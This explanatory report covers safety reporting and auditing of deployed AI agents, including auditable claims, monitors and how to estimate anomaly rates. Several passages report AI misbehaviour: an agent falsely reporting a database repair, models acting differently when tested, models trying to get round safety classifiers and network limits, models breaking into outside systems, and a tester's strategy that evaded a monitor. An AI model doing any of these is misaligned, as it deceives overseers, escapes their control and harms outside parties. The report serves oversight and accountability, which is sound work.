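# Evidence-Based Safety Reporting for Deployed AI Agents

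## Deployed agents and the records they leave

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are software functions that look something up or change something outside the model. Companies use agents to write and run code, to fill in forms on websites, and to answer customers and act on their accounts. An agent is deployed once it does real work on real systems, whether for paying customers or inside the company that built it. Safety reporting for deployed agents means providing figures and records from that work that show how often an agent broke its rules, who permitted its actions, what went wrong, and how its abilities changed over time.

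People affected by an agent rarely see its work. They depend on accounts from the agent, the organisation that runs it or the one that built the model, and the published accounts are thin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, using public information and letters to the companies behind them. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and 135 of its 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact remained empty. Meanwhile, agents have gained more power to act. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that tools that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

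### Model, harness and tools

A language model alone turns text or images into text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a function from context to output, and an agent as a system that wraps calls to the model in interaction with the outside world. The software that does this wrapping is the harness. It runs the agent, executes its tool calls and usually writes its log. It also controls what text reaches the model, which tools the model may call and when the run stops.

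Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, describes the exchange between harness and model as a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools with the inputs each one accepts. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the run stops for another reason, such as a length limit. The model never executes anything itself. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, including web search, so the first record of those actions is made at Anthropic rather than at the company running the agent.

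Every message passes through the harness, so it is the natural place to keep a log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging each step as a standard job of the harness, along with running the tools. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds permission checks and human approval before a tool runs, and storage of traces (step-by-step logs) afterwards. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), changing the harness can improve an agent's performance even when the model stays the same, so a safety report that names only the model does not identify the agent.

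### The parties to an agent's work

An online shop that sells its own goods and those of outside merchants might run an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The developer is the organisation that built the model. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, in this case the shop. The user is the customer who writes in. If a refund comes out of an outside merchant's balance, that merchant is an affected third party, despite having had no contact with the agent.

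In practice a further company often stands between developer and operator. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, offers a product called Breeze in which businesses set up their own agents on top of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product: the platform cannot foresee every use that its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Each holds some of the facts that a safety report needs. (Their index admits only general-purpose products that can make at least three tool calls unaided and can change things on a computer. A refund agent built for one shop would be too narrow for it, though it is an agent in the ordinary sense.)

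### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a £40 refund. The harness sends the model this message, the shop's refund rules and the list of tools. The model's first output calls a tool that looks up the order, and the harness returns the price and delivery date. Its next output contains a few lines of reasoning, then a call to the refund tool with the order number, the amount and the card to credit. The model's "decision" here means a computed output and implies nothing about intention.

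Before any money moves, software has to check permission. The harness can apply its own rule, say a limit of £100 per refund. A stricter set-up also consults an authorisation server, a separate service that issues permissions, called grants, for stated actions. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own chat window does not create a grant. The harness then passes the refund to a payment gateway, the firm that carries card payments between shops and banks, and the customer's bank credits the account, often some days later. The agent ends the conversation by telling the customer that the £40 is on its way.

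| Step | Record | Writer | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, with time and account | Harness | What the customer asked for |
| Model's decision | The model's output, with any reasoning text | Harness, which stores the model's text | What the model produced before the call |
| Tool call | Tool, order number, amount, card, result | Harness | What the agent requested and what came back |
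| Permission check | A grant or a refusal | Authorisation server | Whether permission for this refund existed, and from when |
| Payment, sent | The refund transaction | Payment gateway | That the gateway sent this amount to this card |
| Payment, received | An entry on the account | Bank | That the money arrived |
| Closing summary | The final message | Agent | What the agent told the customer |

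Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, holds that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since. The writer is the party whose software produced the record. Three of the seven records above come from the harness, so a single fault there can corrupt all three. Suppose the refund tool takes too long to reply, so the harness logs a failed call and tries again, and the second attempt succeeds. If the first attempt also went through, the gateway has recorded two £40 refunds but the harness has logged only one. Nobody reading the harness's log alone would find the extra payment. Someone has to compare the two records, which requires an order number or other identifier that appears in both.

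The closing summary is the weakest of the seven records as evidence of what happened, because the agent writes it and nothing forces it to match the others. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a database repair although its code discarded every database instruction.

Zhao's own example is an invented firm whose agent sends emails. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a record, but all three records come from departments of the firm that runs the agent. A refund has more independent records, because the payment gateway and the bank are outside companies with their own reasons to keep accurate accounts. An agent that edits files on its operator's servers may leave no trace outside the operator. Some facts, such as whether the kettle was broken, cannot be established from any record in the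 table.

The shop could also produce the agent's settings, which include the £100 ceiling. Zhao separates such documents from records of runs. The settings establish what the agent was able to do in March, but checking whether it followed the refund rules requires the March records.

How much of this an operator records depends partly on cost. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents open accounts for new clients. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical, and that even a bank willing to pay would find the data scattered among parties that do not share it. They advise operators to log at a chosen level of detail and to watch high-stakes deployments more closely. That seems right for refunds, where the tool calls and their amounts matter far more than the small talk around them, but it means that a record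 may be missing because the operator saved money on logging, even though the event took place. Users see even less. Of the products in Staufer and colleagues' index, ten show detailed traces of actions along with the model's reasoning, and six summarize the reasoning without showing detailed tool calls.

### Review afterwards and checks beforehand

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of a system in operation, including whether the service stays up. A refund agent's service could stay up all the time while the agent paid the wrong people.

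Some monitors review an agent's records after it has acted. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses on its own staff's coding agents. After a session ends, a model reads the tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning, looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it comes too late to prevent misconduct in that session, though it can limit the damage and guide a repair.

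A check before the action can hold the refund until a program or a person clears it. Many products reserve this for risky moments. In Staufer and colleagues' index, four browser agents ask for the user's approval only at steps such as logging in or paying. A check delays every action it covers, adds computing cost, and stalls honest customers' refunds when it raises a false alarm. Engineering can greatly reduce the computing cost. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's real-time filters for model outputs, which at first added 23% to the computing cost. That fell to about 1% after Anthropic ran a light check on all traffic and kept the expensive analysis for the small part that looked risky.

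Review afterwards is probably enough for small refunds, which a shop can correct or absorb. A payment of £5,000 or the deletion of a customer's account needs a check beforehand. The timing of the check also changes what a reported figure means. "Twelve flagged refunds" means twelve refunds that were paid if the monitor reads finished sessions, but twelve attempts that were stopped if the monitor blocks them.

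### Agents that developers run for themselves

In a customer deployment, the developer and operator are usually separate organisations, and each can see part of the other's product. In an internal deployment, one organisation is both developer and operator, and its employees use the agents to write code, run experiments and change internal systems. Rao and colleagues define post-deployment as starting when a system is in at least partial working operation, which includes these internal agents. The agents may use a model that no customer has yet received.

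Outsiders see much less of the work agents do inside companies, because no shop or payment gateway keeps a separate record of it. Public catalogues offer little help either. Staufer and colleagues, who worked from public information, left out company-internal products. Yet internal agents can reach valuable systems and data, and harm from them can spread outside the company. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They also note that Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents. Such disclosures are voluntary and describe a method, so a reader who wants to know how the agents behaved also needs the monitoring results.

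### Test scores and reports from use

Most published safety figures come from tests that a developer runs before release. For the refund agent, a tester might write 500 imaginary complaints, some of them fraudulent, and count how many the agent handles correctly. Such a test is useful because the tester knows the right answer to every case, can include frauds that a shop might meet once a year, and risks nobody's money.

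A test score still cannot replace a report on the agent in use. Rao and colleagues give several reasons. Testers work mostly in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. A model can also give different outputs for the same input, so one run through the 500 cases does not establish what the agent will do next time. And researchers have found models that detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in real use. Zhao adds that a sound evaluation result may not carry over to a new deployment or data source.

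Safety tests also often cover only the model. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent for only four of the 30 products they examined. The shop's agent has its own harness, tools and refund rules, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

A report from use starts with what the agent did after deployment. It might state that the agent paid 60,000 refunds in a year and that 30 of them broke the shop's rules. These were real refunds, made to the shop's own customers by the agent in its deployed harness. But no answer key exists, so somebody had to look for the violations, and the accuracy of the count depends on how well they searched.

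### Who reads the reports

A business considering buying or renting an agent has to decide whether to deploy it and with what limits, such as whether it can pay refunds unattended and up to what amount. The business needs evidence from deployments like its own, and it can often ask for records as a condition of the contract.

Regulators decide whether to investigate and whether an operator or developer met a legal duty. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically. As Zhao explains, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, and Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is generally considered high-risk, but a refund agent probably would not be.

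An insurer has to decide whether to cover the shop's losses and at what price. If the agent wrongly issues 30 refunds a year, averaging £45 each, the expected loss is a trivial £1,350 a year. But the same model and harness handle every refund, so one fault can repeat across thousands of payments before anyone notices. The insurer also needs to know how much the agent can pay out in an hour and how quickly the shop can stop it.

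Members of the public, including the merchant whose balance pays for the refunds, have to decide whether to deal with companies that use such agents and what rules to ask of legislators. They have the least evidence, since they can rarely demand any of the seven records and mostly read what the operator or the developer chooses to publish.

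## What makes a safety claim checkable

Companies tend to describe their agents in single sentences, such as "a person approves every payment," "we log every action," or "our agent is safe." To check such a claim, a reader has to know what would make it false. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it contains no rule that a refund could break and no period to examine. Even if the shop handed over all seven records for every refund it ever paid, a critic and a defender could read them and both keep their opinions.

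### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things, all of them before the check begins:

- The policy and its version. "Refund limit, version 2: no refund above £100 unless a person approved a grant for it first" would do. "Our refund rules" would not, since the shop may change them in the middle of a month.
- The actions and the period, such as all refunds that the agent paid from 1 to 31 March.
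- The records that would settle the matter and the writer of each. The checker must be able to obtain them. Here they are the payment gateway's transactions and the authorisation server's grants.
- The decision rule, which states what the records must show for each possible verdict.

An operator needs to define a safety claim before reading the records. Otherwise, they can pick a month without accidents, or whichever interpretation of the policy the agent happened to satisfy.

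The definition builds on earlier work about single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an auditor can tell from the record that an action complied with a rule or violated it. Often the auditor can do neither. For example, if a log notes that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, the auditor cannot tell whether the query touched forbidden data. The paper proves that if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant entry, the question stays undecidable however many events the log contains. A claim about a whole month has the same problem, and it also requires somebody to show that the list of actions is complete.

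### What the method takes from auditing

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) governs assurance engagements in which an accountant examines something other than past financial statements and reports a conclusion to readers. Before accepting the work, the accountant must establish that suitable criteria exist, that readers will have access to them, and that the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as suitable criteria. If a precondition is missing and the client cannot fix the problem, the accountant must decline unless the law requires the engagement. An accountant asked to confirm only that "our agent is safe" should therefore turn the work down, because the claim comes with no suitable criteria.

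In Zhao's adaptation, the policy supplies the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Auditing also distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the record contains every event it should. According to exam guidance from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, an auditor tests occurrence by tracing a ledger entry back to the underlying documents, and completeness by tracing the documents forward to the entry.

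The duplicated kettle refund would pass the first test, because the one refund in the harness's log has a match at the payment gateway. Only the second test, which starts from the gateway's list, would reveal the extra £40.

Zhao leaves out other parts of professional practice, including sampling, auditor independence and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to readers). Without a materiality threshold, the method is strict. One improper refund of £2 contradicts a claim about every refund, though an accountant might call it trivial. An operator with 60,000 refunds a year can seldom truthfully claim that all of them were proper, and may do better to publish the rate of improper refunds.

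### Three verdicts, and one claim about March

A check can return one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in its scope violated the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker names the missing record. An undecidable verdict describes the state of the records and should not be read as praise or criticism.

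Zhao applies the verdicts to his invented firm, whose agent summarizes a folder and emails documents. He made up the records for teaching, and no agent ran. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

P-7 requires the authorisation server to have issued a grant that specifies the email's recipient and the hash of its attachment, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, and grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. The check uses the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every external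 email has to pass through.

The rewritten claim is weaker than the original, which went beyond what the firm can check. It no longer covers emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch at once.

Zhao then gives the checker five different bodies of evidence. In State A, the checker has only the agent's settings. They include an approval step and allow the agent to email any address, although its task involves a single outside lawyer. The checker learns that the agent could email more people than its task required. But the settings contain no emails, so the checker can't determine whether the claim about March is true.

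State B adds the records of one email, tx-19. The authorisation server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and hash match in all three records, including a hash that the gateway computed itself. This email met P-7, but the March claim still requires the same result for every other email.

In State C, the agent has sent email tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway has delivered it. The agent's log records a click on "approve" in the chat interface as confirmation but identifies no grant. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. These records contradict the March claim. *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, likewise requires software to tie such clicks to a grant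 from the authorisation server before treating them as permission. The user may well have wanted the email sent, but the verdict concerns P-7 and doesn't settle the user's intention or legal responsibility.

State D concerns tx-31. The agent's log shows no grant and no identifier linking the email to other records, and the firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the checker would be wrong to report a violation. The email is therefore undecidable, and the lost log becomes a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

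In State E, the agent's log carries valid signatures and no entry appears altered. However, the log lists three emails with attachments, and the gateway shows four from the agent's account. If an event is never logged, the signatures on the other entries remain valid. As in State C, the authorisation server has no grant for the fourth email. But the agent shares its account, so a person could have sent that email, and P-7 applies here only to emails from the agent. The fourth email is undecidable until some other record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

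The overall verdict on March is "contradicted", and tx-23 alone is enough to establish it. The logging gaps that left other emails undecidable look easy to fix. Every send would need a linking identifier, and the gateway would need to record which program connected. Logging only a published minimum may not be enough to make a claim checkable. Kasselman's draft requires every audit event to include the action requested but not the recipient, so a firm that logged only the required fields could not test P-7 from its own log.

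How well the method works with real auditors and messy records is unknown. Zhao did not test this, but proposes a trial that involves planting known violations in complete records, deleting fields or whole logs, and counting how often checkers reach the right verdict and how often they falsely report violations.

### Why one exception is enough

Zhao proves that one email can refute the claim under the following assumptions. The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their own records but never invent any. The independent writers, which are the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter those records. A complete log contains every event of its kind for its period.

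If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, then the claim that every email had a grant is false. Every possible history of March that would have produced these records includes the email, because nobody fabricated the record of it, and lacks a grant covering it, because the complete log would contain one. The checker can therefore reject the claim without examining the other emails, even if half the remaining records are missing.

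Supporting the claim that the agent sent no email without a grant in March takes more evidence than contradicting it. Suppose the checker has only the agent's log, which lists emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. Those may have been the only emails sent, or the agent may also have sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". To support the claim, the checker needs a record that would look different if *c* had been sent, such as the gateway's, and good reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway.

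The logic is simple, but it is useful because it shows which records must be complete. When the violation is a missing grant, contradicting the claim requires a grant log that is complete for the relevant period, but not a complete list of emails. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the list of emails is complete, and a valid grant for each email on it. Gaps elsewhere in the grant log would not matter. The assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the proof. Few operators would incriminate themselves, so it is easy to accept that an operator's log contains no invented violations, but it is harder to accept that the gateway and the authorisation server are beyond the operator's control when, as in the example, other teams in the same firm run them.

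### Six claims that operators make

Zhao applies the same approach to six common claims. The table lists the evidence each claim would need and the questions that would remain open even if the operator produced all of it.

| Claim as stated | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records for the model, tools and controls match the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model covers the controls around it |
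| "Every external action is logged." | Each action matches, in both directions, an entry in an independent record that every such action must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A grant that a person approved, covering each action and its details and valid when the action ran | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
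| "The agent follows policy P." | The text and version in force, applied to the records of actions and grants | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures that verify against keys and a checkpoint in another party's hands; a comparison with a record that the agent does not write | That nobody could tamper with the log; events that no second record covers |
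| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The exact version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The claim about logs is too strong as worded. Signatures can expose later edits, which makes a log tamper-evident, but no evidence in the row could show that tampering is impossible. A careful operator would drop the word "tamper-proof" and name the independent record. "Over-privilege" in the last row means an agent's settings give it more access than its task requires.

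### Safety cases, benchmark scores and certificates

In a safety case, a developer argues that a system is safe. The argument can combine test results, design features and expert judgement, and it is usually about how the system will behave in future. An auditable claim about an agent's actions is much narrower and covers only what the agent has already done. A safety case can use such a claim as a premise. For example, a safety case for the refund agent might rest partly on the premise that no refund above £100 went out last year without a grant. A checker could determine from records whether that premise is true, but whether it is enough to justify the conclusion would still be a matter of argument.

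A benchmark score summarizes performance on a fixed set of test cases, so it can leave out a good deal. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, which he and colleagues built to score methods for detecting over-privilege in 1,187 agent configurations. One method had an overall F1 score of 0.654, while a rule that flags every configuration scored 0.601. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.) Across the benchmark's six data sources, the method's scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them it did slightly worse than flagging everything. On the source where it scored highest, a rule that used only the order of declarations scored 1.000, so high scores there are due in large part to how the data was assembled.

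Equal scores can also rest on unequal evidence. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) took four similar-looking inputs from existing agent traces and scored each on a twelve-field measure of whether the stored evidence was enough to reconstruct the agent's decisions. The scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833. This small, single-author demonstration shows that such differences exist but gives little idea of how common they are.

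A certificate attests that a system passed a check, so its value depends on what was checked. Solozobov describes a proposed scheme, ADAS, that turns legal duties into automatic checks a model must pass before deployment. Its software verifies that every required type of evidence is present, correctly hashed and internally consistent, then issues a certificate for that deployment. Such a certificate could be genuine and still not settle a claim about what the agent did in March, because it authorises the deployment and does not cover the agent's later behaviour. A buyer who receives a certificate should ask for the policy, scope, records and decision rule behind it.

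### Narrow claims that reassure nobody

Operators write their own claims, and Zhao's definition sets no minimum scope. The shop could claim that every refund its agent paid on 3 March was below £100. The gateway's records might support this within minutes, but a prospective buyer would learn almost nothing from it. The email claim is also too narrow, though less obviously, because P-7 would not cover an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of an email instead of attaching it.

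Readers can see the limits of a precise claim. "A person approves every external email" sounds broad, but the firm had no records that could support it. Auditors also have tests for narrow claims that leave out worse results. Under IAASB's standard, an accountant may report on one part of a larger subject, but should consider whether that part meets the readers' needs and whether the organisation is omitting more significant activities with worse results. Criteria written specially for the engagement are unsuitable if the outcome would mislead its readers. The standard also considers an engagement more likely to have a sound purpose if the intended readers helped choose the criteria.

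This suggests that, for agents, buyers and regulators should write the claims and operators should answer them. Zhao recommends part of this when he advises buyers to request claims in auditable form. However, his definition lacks an equivalent of the accountants' tests of relevance, and would be stronger with one. Even then, the merchant whose balance pays for the shop's refunds has no contract that would let them demand a better claim. A long list of supported claims can also miss a danger that nobody thought to write a policy about.

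### Properties that no field records

Many of the properties people most want from an agent do not appear in any record. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to structural policies, which a program can check from recorded fields, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval. A rule such as "The agent does not deceive customers" cannot be checked this way, because even if the harness stores every word the agent wrote, no field will show whether those words misled anyone. Zhao accepts this limit and leaves such rules outside the method.

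The shop could instead claim that whenever its agent told a customer in March that a refund was on its way, the payment gateway had a transaction for that amount. Records can settle this claim, and checking it would catch one plain and harmful kind of false statement. Human reviewers could check for other kinds of misleading message. The accountants' standard allows human judgement, provided that different practitioners can apply the criteria with reasonably consistent results. The shop could write down what counts as a misleading message, have two reviewers read the same conversations separately, and publish how often they agreed. This takes labour, and reviewers who read only a sample can estimate how often messages mislead but cannot support a claim about every message.

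These checks would not catch every kind of deception. An agent can mislead a customer using only true statements, for instance by leaving out that the customer was entitled to £60 and not £40. Calling a false message deceptive also usually implies something about why the agent produced it, which has to be established with evidence beyond the stored text, such as experiments on the model. A shop whose records support the claim about refund messages should publish that claim in those words, and not under the heading "our agent is honest".

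## Anomaly rates and how to report them

A shop that found 30 improper refunds among 60,000 can publish a rate of 0.05%. That rate depends on what the shop counted as a violation, which total it divided by and how many violations its search missed. Changing any of these can change the rate more than a real change in the agent's behaviour would.

### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is agent behaviour that departs from a stated policy or baseline, whether or not it does harm. A £100 ceiling on refunds is a policy. A baseline describes the agent's usual behaviour, such as making two to five tool calls per refund. An agent that makes forty calls for one refund may have broken no rule, but someone should find out why it made so many. A baseline needs a date, because an operator that recalculates it every month can miss a slow change in the agent's behaviour.

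Logs also contain events that resemble anomalies or overlap with them:

| Event | Example | Is it an anomaly? |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent refunds the right amount but misstates the delivery date | Only if a policy or baseline covers it |
| Refusal | The agent declines to refund a kettle bought six years ago | Usually not, though a sudden rise in refusals departs from the baseline |
| Blocked attempt | The agent requests a £5,000 refund and the authorisation server refuses | Yes, though no money moved |
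| Incident | The agent pays £150 without a grant | Usually, but harm can also come from obeying a bad rule |
| Flag | A monitor marks a conversation as suspicious | Unknown until someone checks |

A report should list blocked attempts separately from completed actions. Suppose a shop's agent requests 50 refunds above the limit every month. If the shop counts only the refunds it pays, a stricter permission check that blocks them all will cut the anomaly count to zero, even though the agent still makes the same 50 requests. If the shop combines paid refunds and blocked attempts in one total, the count will stay at 50 and won't show that the check is working.

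Incidents also need a separate count, because they can occur without anomalies. If a clerk mistakenly enters the policy's payment ceiling as £1,000, the agent can follow the policy and still overpay hundreds of customers, with no anomaly recorded.

A run, meaning one task from the request to the final answer, can end correctly and still contain an anomaly. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for improving customer-service agents, therefore checks both business outcomes, such as whether the agent took the required steps, and every decision along the way, including whether the replies complied with policy. The paper treats an appropriate handoff to human staff as a correct outcome. An operator that counted every handoff as a failure would penalise its agent for caution.

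### What to divide by

In one month the shop's agent might handle 20,000 conversations, make 100,000 tool calls, pay 5,000 refunds and run for 1,000 hours in total. If 10 refunds broke the rules, the shop could truthfully report an anomaly rate of 0.05% of conversations, 0.01% of tool calls, 0.2% of refunds or one per 100 hours.

The right denominator for an anomaly rate depends on the reader's decision. A customer who wants to know how often a conversation goes wrong needs the rate per run. An insurer that pays for wrong refunds needs the rate per refund. A rate per hour suits agents that work unattended for long periods, where a single run might last all day. Actions are the easiest denominator to inflate. If an update makes the agent look up every order twice, the rate per action falls even though refunds go wrong as often as before.

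The best default denominator for an anomaly rate is probably the number of privileged actions, meaning those that can do serious damage, such as moving money, deleting data or widening access. Harmless lookups can't dilute that rate. But it doesn't naturally cover an agent that misleads a customer without touching any money, so an operator should publish the raw count of anomalies along with more than one denominator.

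Published rates can be hard to convert into rates per task. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model) gives a rate per completion, which is a single output of the model. While monitoring the model's internal use, Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to reach a service without permission. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained such behaviour. A long coding task can take hundreds of completions. If every task took 200 and each attempt fell in a different task, a rate just under 0.01% of completions would mean that almost 2% of tasks contained an attempt.

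A report should also specify which runs its denominator includes. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs, which gives a rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. These details matter because a run with no route to the internet could not have produced such an incident. If most of the runs had no route, the rate among the rest was more than double the overall rate.

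Runs can also be missing from the denominator for reasons related to the anomalies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts, because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. Runs that end abruptly are unlikely to be representative of all runs, so an operator should report how many runs it lost and why.

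### Why severity classes need separate rates

Suppose the shop finds 500 anomalies in the spring and 300 in the summer, a fall of 40%. In the spring, 498 were replies that omitted the returns address, and 2 were refunds to a stranger's card. In the summer, the figures were 290 and 10. The total fell because the trivial fault became less common, even though the serious fault became five times as frequent.

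Separate counts for each class let readers apply their own weights, whereas a weighted score would use weights chosen by the shop. The shop should define the classes before it sorts the cases, preferably by features that somebody else could check, such as the amount of money involved, whether the shop could reverse the action, and whether anyone outside the company lost anything.

Severity also affects the chance of detection. A monitor might find nearly every missing address, because the text is either there or not, but miss half the refunds to strangers' cards. Average recall across both classes would mostly reflect how well the monitor finds missing addresses. Each class therefore needs its own recall figure as well as its own count.

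### From flags to real anomalies

A monitor makes two kinds of mistake. Its recall, *s*, is the share of real anomalies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, *q*, is the share of normal runs that it flags wrongly. If *p* is the true share of runs that contain an anomaly, the share of runs flagged, *f*, has two parts:

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

The first part is the anomalies that the monitor caught, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives:

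*p* = (*f* − *q*) / (*s* − *q*)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

With 1,200 flags in 1,000,000 runs and a false-positive rate *q* of 0.1%, the flag rate *f* is 0.12% and *f* − *q* is 0.02%. If recall is 60%, the anomaly rate *p* is 0.0002 / 0.599, or about 334 anomalies per million runs. If recall is 30%, *p* is 0.0002 / 0.299, or about 669 per million.

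| Recall | Real anomalies | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 334 | 200 | 134 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 669 | 201 | 468 | 999 |

About 200 of the 1,200 flags, or about one in six, are real anomalies whether the monitor's recall is 60% or 30%. Checking every flag therefore does not measure recall, because staff could not tell whether the monitor had missed 134 other anomalies (at 60% recall) or 468 (at 30%).

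The estimate is also sensitive to the false-positive rate. With 60% recall, raising that rate from 0.1% to 0.11% cuts the estimate from 334 to 167. At 0.12% the estimate is zero, and above that it is negative, which means that the inputs are wrong or that chance produced unusually few flags. Even if the false-positive rate is exactly right, random variation in a count of about 1,200 flags gives the estimate of 334 a 95% range of roughly 220 to 450 real anomalies.

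An operator can avoid much of this trouble by checking all the flags. If staff confirm 200 anomalies and recall is 60%, the estimate is 200 / 0.6, or about 333, and no longer depends on *q*. Recall is still difficult to measure. The direct way is to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. In the first case, the 998,800 unflagged runs contain 134 missed anomalies, so a reviewer would have to read about 7,500 runs, on average, to find one.

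Developers test monitors on cases they know to be bad, and the share caught depends heavily on which cases they use. In Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, one monitor of internal agents flagged 100% of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven internal transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risk. It caught almost nothing against the best strategy found by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If a monitor had found 200 confirmed anomalies, the estimated total would be 200 at the first catch rate and 280 at the second. The third rate is too close to zero to give a useful estimate.

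A monitor's recall also depends on what information it has access to. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors had access to the agent's reasoning.

A flag rate from real traffic isn't an anomaly rate, because it also depends on the monitor. Early in the internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitor flagged 0.3% of the traffic it read. Anthropic then switched to a version that reasons before it answers, which flagged 1% of the later traffic it read. The agents' work may have changed, but the new monitor also scored higher on most of the tests, so the switch probably caused at least part of the rise.

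Anthropic marks these flag rates "lower is better", which makes sense if nearly all the flags are false alarms. But if an analyst used 1% as the false-positive rate and applied the formula to the same traffic, *f* would equal *q* and the result would be zero anomalies whatever the agents had done. The false-positive rate has to come from runs that someone has independently established to be normal. All three inputs must also use the same unit, so a recall measured on whole conversations can't be combined with a flag rate measured on single completions.

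### What zero means

Suppose the monitor reads 10,000 runs and staff confirm no anomalies. A single run produces a detection only if it contains an anomaly and the monitor catches it, which has probability *p* × *s*. The probability that *n* independent runs produce no detection is (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ. For small rates, this falls to 5% when *n* × *p* × *s* is about 3. If the true rate were higher than

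3 / (*n* × *s*)

a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper bound.

With 10,000 runs and 50% recall, the bound is 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, the shop would make 36 improper refunds in a year of 60,000. The shop in the example found 30, so a clean test of 10,000 refunds could not have distinguished its agent from a perfect one. To lower the bound to 0.001% with the same monitor, the shop would need 600,000 clean runs.

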